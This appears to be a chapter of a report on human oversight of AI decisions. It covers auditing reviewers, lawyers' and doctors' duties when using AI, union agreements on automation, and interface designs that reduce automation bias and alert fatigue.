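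In an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. Both groups were equally likely to follow the advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Participants' own biases also affected the outcomes, even with the fair system. In interviews, participants described putting their company's interests ahead of fairness.

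The candidates were fictional, and a recruiter who will meet the person might be more careful. Still, these professionals were free to disagree, and that alone did not make their review real. Even careful reviewers can't detect some bias from single cases. If software rejects 30% of men and 40% of equally qualified women, most individual rejections look ordinary, so somebody has to compare the rejection rates.

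Judges are a useful contrast because they have high status, legal training and protection from dismissal. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when deciding bail. Megan Stevenson analysed more than a million criminal cases and found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. The judges evidently did not feel bound by the score.

The evidence is mixed on whether judges should depart from such scores. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues studied 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw a risk score. Seeing it did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail, and following the algorithm alone would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. But Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of the bail judges in another court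 system did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, so an auditor should first check whether reviewers use such information.

### Auditing one reviewer

Imagine a reviewer who clears 240 yes-or-no cases in a four-hour shift, one a minute without a break, and changes 1% of them, or two or three. A manager might present the 1% as proof that the machine is excellent, and a critic might present it as proof of rubber-stamping. Either could be right. Here are three situations that produce the same figure:

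| Situation | Machine's errors per shift | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is good and the reviewer finds every error | 2.4 | 0 |
| The machine is poor and the reviewer finds one error in ten | 24 | 21.6 |
| The reviewer changes 1% of the cases at random | 12 | 14.2 |

In the last situation, the reviewer adds errors because most of the answers they change were right. A higher rate of changes would not prove that a review is real either, as the bail judges show. If a manager set a target of 5%, a hurried reviewer could meet it by changing 12 cases a shift at random. The auditor needs to know what share of errors the reviewer corrects and what share of right answers they make wrong.

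Timing records are the easiest place to start. If a reviewer handles 240 files in four hours and reading a file takes four minutes, the reviewer can have read at most 60 of them, even if the other 180 took no time. The average of one minute per file also hides how the time was divided. If two cases in which the reviewer changed the decision took 15 minutes each, the other 238 got about 53 seconds each. Logs of which documents the reviewer opened are better evidence, because a reviewer who never opened the applicant's letter did not weigh it. But timing records can only show that a review was inadequate, not that it was proper. The reviewer may have been on a break during a long pause, and a company can raise its average review time by locking the "approve" button for three minutes.

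An auditor can measure how many errors the reviewer catches by planting some. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that baggage screeners see. The auditor could add three cases with a known wrong output to each shift, making sure that none of the results reaches a real applicant. After 20 shifts, there would be 60 planted cases. If the reviewer catches 15, the catch rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 37%, which is precise enough to conclude that most such errors get through.

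The planted errors have to resemble real ones, including the subtle ones, or the test will overstate how well the reviewer catches errors. They should also be rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If an auditor plants many errors in one shift, the reviewer will be more alert than on a normal day. Telling staff that tests occur, but not when, is fairer to them and may keep them more alert.

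Planted errors cover only the kinds of mistake the auditor thought of. Blind re-decisions, like the daily sample in the benefits office, can find others. The auditor gives a second qualified person the complete files of 200 finished cases, chosen at random, and hides both earlier answers. At 20 minutes a case, this takes about 67 hours.

Careful people sometimes disagree, so if the second person reaches a different result in 24 cases, or 12%, the reviewer may not have been wrong in all of them. A third person should therefore decide the same cases blind. If the two blind deciders disagree in 16 cases, much of the 12% may be ordinary disagreement. If they disagree in only four, the reviewer has probably been accepting the machine's errors. The same sample can show whether the reviewer's own changes were improvements, but at a rate of 1% it would contain only about two of them, so the auditor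 should add every changed case from the past few months.

An affected person cannot run these tests but can ask for some of the records: which documents the reviewer opened, how long the case took, what would have changed the result, and how often the reviewer departs from the system's output. A judge can order the company to produce them. If the company cannot produce them, that does not prove its reviewer was careless, but the company may still lose the argument under rules like Colorado's.

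### Holding the firm accountable instead

Some financial regulators doubt that individual reviewers are the right safeguard. Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, have suggested that maintaining overall accountability matters more, as Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. Britain already has rules that could support this approach. Banks must assign areas of responsibility to named senior managers, and regulators can penalise a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

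This approach suits decisions that no person could review one by one, such as blocking suspicious card payments within a fraction of a second. It also puts responsibility on people who can buy a better system, hire more staff or switch the software off, rather than on the reviewer with 240 cases, who can do none of these things. A bank that is responsible for its results also gains nothing by adding a reviewer who only signs off on the system's decisions.

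A senior manager answers for the system as a whole, while a refused borrower wants somebody to look at her loan. A bank that decides 98% of applications correctly may satisfy its regulator, but the other 2% of applicants still need a person with the power to reopen their cases. Penalties usually come long after the harm and do not give the borrower her loan. Reviewers who read files also notice problems that nobody thought to measure, such as a data supplier that has started mixing up people with the same name. Without these reviewers, the bank might learn of the problem only through complaints.

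A regulator could combine the two approaches by holding a named executive responsible for the share of planted errors that reviewers miss. The executive would then have a personal reason to ask whether a reviewer can properly review 240 cases in four hours.

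## Professional norms and workplace agreements

Much of the division of work between people and machines rests on norms and agreements that professions, insurers, employers and unions enforce, often where no statute specifies who must do the task. For example, a bank could write into an executive's contract that the executive is accountable for errors the bank's reviewers miss, without waiting for a regulator to require it.

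### Who enforces a norm

| Source of the norm | Example | Who enforces it | How quickly it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | A lawyer must check what they file | Professional bodies and courts | Months for an advisory opinion, years for a rule |
| Standard of care | A doctor must do what a competent doctor would do | Injured people who sue, judges and juries | Years, case by case |
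| Licensing | Only a lawyer may give legal advice | Licensing boards and courts | Months for a new interpretation, years for a new law |
| Insurance terms | The insurer pays only if a person reviewed the work | The insurer, by refusing a claim | Usually at the yearly renewal |
| Employer policy | Staff may draft with AI but must approve each email | Managers | A day |
| Collective agreement | A studio needs an actor's consent to copy them digitally | The union, through grievances, arbitration and strikes | When the contract expires, often after three to six years |

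A norm from one source can strengthen another. Suppose a clinic lets AI draft letters to patients and tells its doctors to read each one. At first this is only an instruction to staff. But if a doctor doesn't read a letter and an error in it harms the patient, the patient's lawyer can use the instruction as evidence of what careful clinics do. An insurer may then require this check as a condition of cover, and after a few years a clinic without such a policy looks careless.

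Insurers can also discourage the use of AI altogether. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts policy forms for American insurers, has offered standard wording that lets them leave harm from generative AI out of general liability cover.

### Lawyers and invented citations

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. They breached a duty older than AI, under which a lawyer who signs a court filing vouches that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents.

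The American Bar Association (ABA) applied lawyers' professional duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. The ABA can't discipline lawyers, but most states base their binding rules on its model rules. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can do, and how much of its output they must check depends on the tool and the task. They need the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from its users' input, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. A lawyer who charges by the hour may bill for the time spent instructing the tool and reviewing its draft, but not for the time saved by using it.

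*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on reliance on legal AI, distinguishes lawyers from airline pilots because lawyers can examine the AI's output before relying on it. Lawyers must verify an answer independently where they can. Where checking takes a lot of work, they can decline the task, do without the tool, use it only for the parts they can check, redo the work themselves, or check what they can and accept the remaining risk.

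Suppose a brief cites 30 cases. Checking that they all exist might take half an hour, at a minute each. Reading them to see whether they support the argument might take seven and a half hours, at 15 minutes each, which could use up most of the time the AI tool saved. A lawyer under pressure will be tempted to check only that the cases exist.

Later guidance mostly restates these duties. In January 2026 Colorado became the first American state to add AI to its ethics rules, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026). Under the new text, technology's growing role "does not diminish a lawyer's responsibilities under these Rules". The state's supreme court had asked for proposals after the first invented citations appeared in 2023, and the process took more than two years. The New York State Bar Association approved its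 own guidelines in October 2026. It told lawyers not to bill for time that AI saved them or for learning to use a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*.

Lawyers still break the rule. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, collects court decisions about material that AI invented and had found 2,334 worldwide by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The United States alone has about 1.3 million lawyers, so these cases involve a small share of the profession, though the database includes only cases that a court noticed and wrote about.

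The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He mainly credits better AI models, but some of the decline may be due to cases that have not yet been added. The database held 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, the November total includes 944 cases from before 2026, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 of them after the end of 2025. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise too.

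Penalties for AI errors in court filings vary widely. Charlotin's entries for April 2026 mostly list warnings for people without lawyers. Several lawyers paid between $1,000 and $2,500, and one in Alabama had to pay $17,200. A New York judge ended a case over false citations and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A Los Angeles judge chose $999.99, one cent below the amount that requires a report to the State Bar of California, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. Judges have made the same mistake. In a Georgia case that Charlotin attributes to both a prosecutor and a judge, the state's supreme court threw out the trial court's order.

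It is harder to decide how to treat lawyers who sign other people's work. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had breached conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities but fined only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. Sparing him was fair in that he had little chance to check it. But if courts always did this, local lawyers would have less reason to insist on seeing briefs earlier.

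Larger fines may not help much. An invented case is one of the easiest errors for an opponent to find, so a lawyer who weighed the risk would look up the case before citing it. Most of these filings are therefore more likely to be oversights than deliberate risks, and software that checks every citation before filing would probably prevent more of them than larger fines would. The non-profit Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers developers a free service that compares citations with a collection of more than 18 million.

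Such software can't detect when a real case is cited for a point it doesn't support. Hicks also describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped a client's strong arguments. Only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice these errors, and a judge has nothing obvious to sanction.

Interviews suggest that lawyers want to keep tasks such as final authorship, review, strategy and client contact for people. Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) interviewed 22 legal professionals for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, 20 of whom used commercial AI assistants. Many used AI to summarise documents or produce first drafts, which they then checked and rewrote. The sample is small and includes academics and retired lawyers, and people's stated preferences may not match what they do under deadline pressure.

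The rule is less clear for AI agents. According to the Washington State Bar Association's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), a 2026 Oregon opinion on agents that handle client intake requires lawyers to supervise the company providing the service, but doesn't treat the agent itself as an assistant under the rule on supervising staff. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), no bar council has yet decided whether a lawyer may let an agent file a document.

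### Doctors can be blamed either way

In *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), six doctors described AI that suggested diagnoses or marked scans, while they made the final decision and remained accountable for it. Bank employees in the same study had to explain loan refusals that software had decided. The doctors' authority matched their responsibility much better than the bank employees' did, but it also exposed them to blame whenever they disagreed with the software.

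Suppose software marks a spot on a lung scan that the radiologist thinks is a blood vessel. If she dismisses the spot and it turns out to be cancer, the patient's lawyer will show the jury the mark. If she orders a biopsy that injures the patient and the spot was a vessel, the lawyer will argue that a competent radiologist would have recognized it.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors who follow an AI recommendation should be able to give a medical reason. It said doctors who depart from one should record why and be ready to defend the choice. This is sensible advice, but it gives doctors who consult the software something more to justify, whether or not they follow its recommendation.

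A doctor is negligent only if the care falls below the expected standard and causes harm. In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that this makes it legally safest for doctors to give standard care whatever the AI recommends. Doctors would then use AI mainly to confirm what they already planned to do, and patients would not benefit when the AI correctly recommended something else.

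The standard can change, however. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most owners didn't supply radios then, but the judge held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device. American courts have traditionally deferred more to custom in medicine, but if further trials confirm the breast-screening results, a clinic that reads mammograms without AI may have to explain why.

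Two experiments suggest how juries might judge doctors who use AI advice. In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had received advice from an AI system and whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, they judged the doctor no more favourably for rejecting the advice than for accepting it.

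In two experiments, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had found the bleed, about 73% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. Participants read short descriptions and didn't deliberate as a jury, so the percentages are weak evidence about real verdicts. It is still plausible that jurors would be harder on a doctor who missed a disease the AI found, because the AI's success makes the mistake look avoidable.

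Lawsuits also follow only some mistakes. Suppose software marks 100 spots, five of which are cancer. A radiologist who dismisses them all could face five claims and will get no credit for the 95 correct dismissals. If she follows up all 100, she orders 95 unnecessary examinations, few of which will lead to a lawsuit. Fear of liability therefore pushes doctors towards following up the software's alarms, even if each jury judges its own case reasonably.

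Patients may dislike the use of AI even when nothing has gone wrong. In a 2025 experiment by Moritz Reis and colleagues, 1,276 American adults looked at advertisements for family doctors. They rated doctors who mentioned using AI as somewhat less competent, trustworthy and empathic, even when the doctors used it only for administration. Doctors who advertise their use of AI may therefore lose patients, even though they may also lose a lawsuit for not using it.

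### Finding growths without the software

If the standard of care comes to include AI, doctors will do less work without it. A study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) suggests how this could affect their skills. The four Polish centres in the study had begun using software that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

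Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards they did so in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the decline.

But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The total number of examinations, including those with the software, also rose over the same period from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more rushed. The detection rate with the software was 25.3%, also lower than the rate before its introduction. Since such software usually increases detection, the later patients may have had fewer growths, or the heavier workload may have affected all examinations. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients but could not rule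 out these explanations.

The study therefore gives reason to worry about skill decay but doesn't prove it. It also can't show whether doctors had lost an ability or were briefly less attentive because they had become used to the software's marks. A hospital could find out by switching the software off on random days and tracking each doctor's detection rate for a year or more. The days without software would also give doctors the manual practice that Bainbridge recommended for plant operators.

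### What unions have bargained for

Collective agreements contain two kinds of clause about automation. Some reserve a task for people. Others let the employer automate a task but require consent, notice or pay.

The contract for dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts reserves work for people. It keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, which an earlier version defined as "devoid of human interaction". Members ratified the current contract in February 2025, and it runs until September 2030. Ports may still use semi-automated cranes but, according to press reports, must add a worker for each additional one. This rule protects jobs directly, whether or not a port needs the extra worker.

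The screenwriters' 2023 agreement stated that AI cannot write "literary material", the contract's term for scripts and similar work. Studios could still generate scripts with AI, but they could not use them to reduce a writer's credit or pay. A studio that gave a writer an AI draft to revise had to disclose that the draft was AI-generated and treat the writer as the first author. Studios could not require writers to use AI, and writers needed the studio's consent to use it.

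Under the actors' agreement of the same year, a studio that made a digital copy of an actor during a production needed the actor's consent to use it, and generally had to pay the actor for the days they would have worked. For an artificial performer that resembled no particular person, the studio had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

A pay clause of this kind can influence an employer's choice as much as a ban. If a digital copy costs as much as the actor's working days, the studio saves no wages by using it, so it will use one mainly to make a scene better or safer. Requiring only the actor's consent is weaker, because an unknown actor who fears losing a part can hardly refuse. For the same reason, European regulators generally don't treat a job applicant's consent as valid under the GDPR.

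Unions have to win norms set by contract again every few years, which is a weakness of such norms. Both Hollywood agreements, for example, were due to expire in mid-2026. These norms also bind only the employers who sign. But they can cover a new kind of work long before a legislature does. Nurses who went on strike in New York City in January 2026 obtained contracts with safeguards on AI, according to their union.

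### Whom the norms protect

Economists often object that such norms mainly protect people who already have the jobs. For example, North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, ordered other businesses to stop whitening teeth. In 2015, the US Supreme Court noted that few of the dentists' complaints had mentioned possible harm to customers, and that most had been about low prices. It held that the board was not immune from competition law.

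The objection also has some force in law. If only lawyers may give legal advice, people who can't afford a lawyer may turn to a chatbot, file what it produces, and receive warnings from the court like those that make up much of Charlotin's database.

Professionals reply that they know where the machine fails, and they are often right. A lawyer who knows the client is well placed to notice a needless concession, and dockworkers had reason to doubt the promises of port automation. In a 2018 McKinsey survey, port operators reported that automation had cut operating costs by 15 to 35% but lowered productivity by 7 to 15%. However, practitioners know most about the failures they have seen, and they can misjudge how their own performance compares with the machine's. Most radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues would have done better by copying the AI.

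One way to test a norm is to ask whether its defenders can name a failure that the person prevents, and whether anyone has measured it. The lawyer's duty to check citations passes easily, because invented cases waste the time of courts and opponents, and each takes only a minute to find. Pilots who oppose smaller crews can also name specific failures, such as a colleague's sudden illness. The requirement for an extra worker for each crane is harder to defend as a safety measure. It may still be a fair way to share the gains from automation, but the union should then defend it on those grounds.

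The check also shows who a norm doesn't cover. People without a lawyer file most of the invented citations, and the lawyers' code of conduct doesn't apply to them, so bar associations that want to protect the public from such citations could start with this group.

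## Designing advice and alerts that people use well

A professional code can require a radiologist or a lawyer to check what software produced, but the design of the interface affects how well they check. The designer of a system that advises on individual decisions must choose when the person sees the advice, what appears beside it, how much effort it demands and what happens if the person does nothing. These choices affect how many of the system's errors people correct and how many of its correct answers they wrongly override. A design that improves one often worsens the other.

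### Judging before or after the machine

People who see an answer first tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

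| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misgraded more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the AI system was simulated, so the percentages may not carry over to practice. The experiment also compares wrong suggestions with right ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

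Other estimates are lower. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of certain brain scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% after software had wrongly marked an aneurysm on them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune.

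Requiring people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's may make them rely on it less without making them better at recognising its errors. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Committing first seems to have made them more attached to their own answers.

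*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* gives more favourable evidence for having people judge before they see the AI's assessment. In its two experiments, participants judged legal cases from testimony. When the AI was wrong, people who had not yet seen its assessment judged more accurately than people who had. When the AI was right, the larger experiment found no significant difference between judging before and after seeing the assessment.

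People can still change their minds after committing to an answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw the software's answer. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones.

The order can also influence a language model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, because the trial could reliably detect only a gap of about ten points. However, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next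 steps.

The doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI's list, which was supposed to be independent, then contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The doctor learns very little from that kind of agreement. A designer can prevent it by having the model analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and by hiding the analysis until the doctor has committed to an answer.

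Working alone first also takes time that people may not have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read conflicting documents and write an essay justifying a decision. With ten minutes, those who had a language model for the first third of the time scored 3.80 on average, and those who had it for the last third scored 1.86. With thirty minutes, those with early access scored 4.51 and those with late access scored 5.77. This reversal was statistically significant overall, but the thirty-minute gap between the two groups was not. People who had the model throughout the thirty minutes also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it.

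Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) moved on average about halfway from their own estimate towards the software's, whether or not that improved the estimate. Time pressure strengthened this anchoring. Asking staff for their own judgment before showing them the AI's therefore makes most sense where they have time to form one. If they don't, a designer can at least put the original material above the AI's summary. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews swayed shoppers more when they came before the reviews than after.

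### What to show with the answer

Designers often add explanations hoping that people will notice bad reasoning, but software can produce a plausible argument for a wrong answer as well as for a right one. Checking the argument takes effort, and *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, and that the mere presence of an explanation can improve this impression.

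Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured the effect separately for right and wrong advice. They asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, and GPT-5.1 gave advice that was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants also saw a written explanation, some saw the AI's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone, and others saw both.

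| Addition to the screen | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 74.6%, up from 69.9% | 37.7%, down from 40.0% |
| Separate verdicts | 74.7%, up from 69.8% | 35.8%, down from 41.9% |

The fall in the first row is small enough to be due to chance. Explanations made decisions more accurate overall, but mainly because people followed more of the advice and most of it was right. The separate verdicts made people more likely to accept wrong advice as well as right advice. Participants treated agreement between the two verdicts as proof that the advice was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. If these rates held for a weaker AI, showing the separate verdicts would lower accuracy once the AI was right less than about 55% of the time. Even the group with both additions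 made the right decision only 66.9% of the time, so its members would have done better by always following the AI's advice.

Displays of confidence can backfire in a similar way. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people agreed with a language model more when individual words were marked to show how unsure the model was, but they were no better at finding its errors. Another format, which attached uncertainty to the relations stated in an answer, led people to click fewer links and search the web less. They seem to have used the uncertainty display as a substitute for checking.

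Evidence that a person can check independently is more promising. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation also helped people notice that an answer might be wrong, so software that hides them removes a useful clue. But a source helps only if somebody reads it, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites an experiment in which citations could increase trust even when they gave weak support. A designer can reduce this risk by showing the relevant passage beside the claim, so that people can check it in seconds without opening the full document.

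Language models may need such displays more than older software does, because they write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that this fluency makes automation bias worse, but the studies it identified had not tested this directly. Fluent advice can also improve decisions considerably. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists working with the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed their conclusions in 128 of 500 brain scan cases, 104 times for the better and 24 times for the worse. That raised the share of correct diagnoses from 77% to 93%.

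### How much effort to demand

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to think about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose.

Buçinca and colleagues tested it online with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Two ordinary designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In three forcing designs, people had to click to see the suggestion, answer first and then reconsider, or wait 30 seconds. The forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. This is what happened when the AI was wrong:

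| | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | 64% | 48% | – |
| Found the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing clearly helped, though people still found the right ingredient much less often than those who had no AI. Over all the questions, people did no better with the forcing designs (57% correct) than with the ordinary ones (56%). These figures imply that the forcing designs made people somewhat less accurate when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%.

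If the same rates held for a machine that is right 95% of the time, then in 1,000 cases forcing would lead people to correct about ten more of its 50 errors but also to reject about 48 more of its 950 right answers. Forcing would be worthwhile only if the machine was wrong more than about a fifth of the time, or if following a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one. A designer with an accurate machine should therefore reserve forcing for cases where the machine is least certain or a mistake would be most serious.

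The more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when its advice was wrong. On average, people rated the forcing designs slightly more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked them slightly less overall, though that difference could have been due to chance. Still, a company that chose a design by satisfaction survey could easily pick the one that misled people most. Forcing also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't, so it may barely help some employees even if it helps on average.

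Later experiments found mixed results for the individual measures. When the veterinary radiologists answered before seeing the advice, they agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, having people start without a language model did harm when they had only ten minutes. A compulsory pause is not enough either. Mishra and colleagues made everyone spend at least 20 seconds on each car, and participants still accepted more than half of the wrong advice. A pause may help more if it includes a specific task, such as asking a caseworker to enter the claimant's income from the payslip before the software's figure appears.

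### Defaults and the effort of disagreeing

People are more likely to choose a preselected option because accepting it takes no effort and it looks like the recommended choice. In 2016 Mitesh Patel and colleagues reported that after an American health system made the generic version of a drug the default in its prescribing software, the share of generic prescriptions rose from 75.3% to 98.4%. Doctors could still prescribe the brand by ticking a box. The study compared prescriptions over time and was not randomised, but few other changes would have such a large effect.

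That default worked well because a generic is nearly always an acceptable choice. Preselecting a wrong AI recommendation would also make people more likely to accept it. Before preselecting an option, a designer should therefore consider what would happen if everybody accepted it without reading. If that would cause serious harm, the screen should start with nothing selected.

Small obstacles elsewhere in the software can matter as much as the default. In the German breast-screening study, some radiologists used the AI mainly for examinations tagged as normal, so they often went without it on the examinations that most needed attention. The software was part of the reason. Eisemann and colleagues learned that the AI viewer had a separate list for reading normal examinations quickly, and that annotations did not display properly across different viewers, which was inconvenient when colleagues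 met to discuss a suspicious case.

Making disagreement easy also has a drawback. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. A reasonable aim is to make accepting advice take as much effort as rejecting it. The software could ask for a reason in both cases, but at 20 seconds a case, this would take 80 minutes of a shift with 240 cases. It could instead ask for a reason for a random tenth of all decisions, including both acceptances and rejections.

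### When most alarms are false

An alert interrupts someone when software detects a possible danger. If the danger is rare, most alerts will be false even when the software seems accurate.

Suppose one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, and software flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 prescriptions, the 100 dangerous ones would set off 95 alarms and the 99,900 safe ones would set off 4,995. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, would be real. A doctor who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right about 98% of the time, but would miss all 95 dangerous prescriptions the software caught.

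Catching every dangerous prescription would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 2.0%. Cutting false alarms from 5% of safe prescriptions to 0.5% would raise it to 16%. When a danger is rare, reducing false alarms therefore increases an alarm's credibility much more than improving detection does.

Removing safe cases before people review the rest helps less than it might seem to, because dangerous cases remain rare. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe said that about 0.4% of women screened in North America have breast cancer. If software removed half the examinations, all of them normal, cancer would still be present in only about 0.8% of the rest.

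Doctors often override drug alerts in prescribing software. A 2006 review of studies by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found override rates between 49% and 96%. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who see many irrelevant warnings over time stop paying attention to the important ones. But a high override rate can also mean that doctors are correctly rejecting bad alerts. In 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues reported that doctors in outpatient care had overridden about 53% of alerts. The researchers judged only about half of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. A hospital therefore needs to review whether overrides were appropriate, as well as count them, to know whether doctors are missing important warnings.

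### Ranking and removing alerts

One remedy is to rank alerts by severity, so that only the serious ones interrupt. In 2009 Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same information on drug interactions. Doctors complied with 29% of the alerts at the hospital that ranked them and 10% at the one that showed them all the same way. For the most severe interactions, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the software at the first hospital did not let doctors override those alerts. Other differences between the two hospitals may also explain part of the gap.

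Blocking a prescription can harm patients. In a randomised trial that Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010, software nearly always prevented doctors from ordering a particular antibiotic with the blood thinner warfarin. Doctors gave up the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed a drug that four patients needed. A block is therefore suitable only if almost no patient should have the combination, and doctors need a quick way around it for the exceptions.

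Another remedy is to delete alarms that rarely lead to action. Deborah Whalen and colleagues did this with heart monitors on a hospital ward in Boston, and in 2014 they reported that audible alarms had fallen by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000. A ward that size is too small to show whether the change made rare emergencies easier or harder to miss. Usage records alone are a poor guide to which alerts can be deleted. If doctors overrode all of the last 500 alerts from one rule, the rule may be useless, or the doctors may have stopped reading its alerts. A pharmacist should check a sample of those alerts before anyone deletes the rule.

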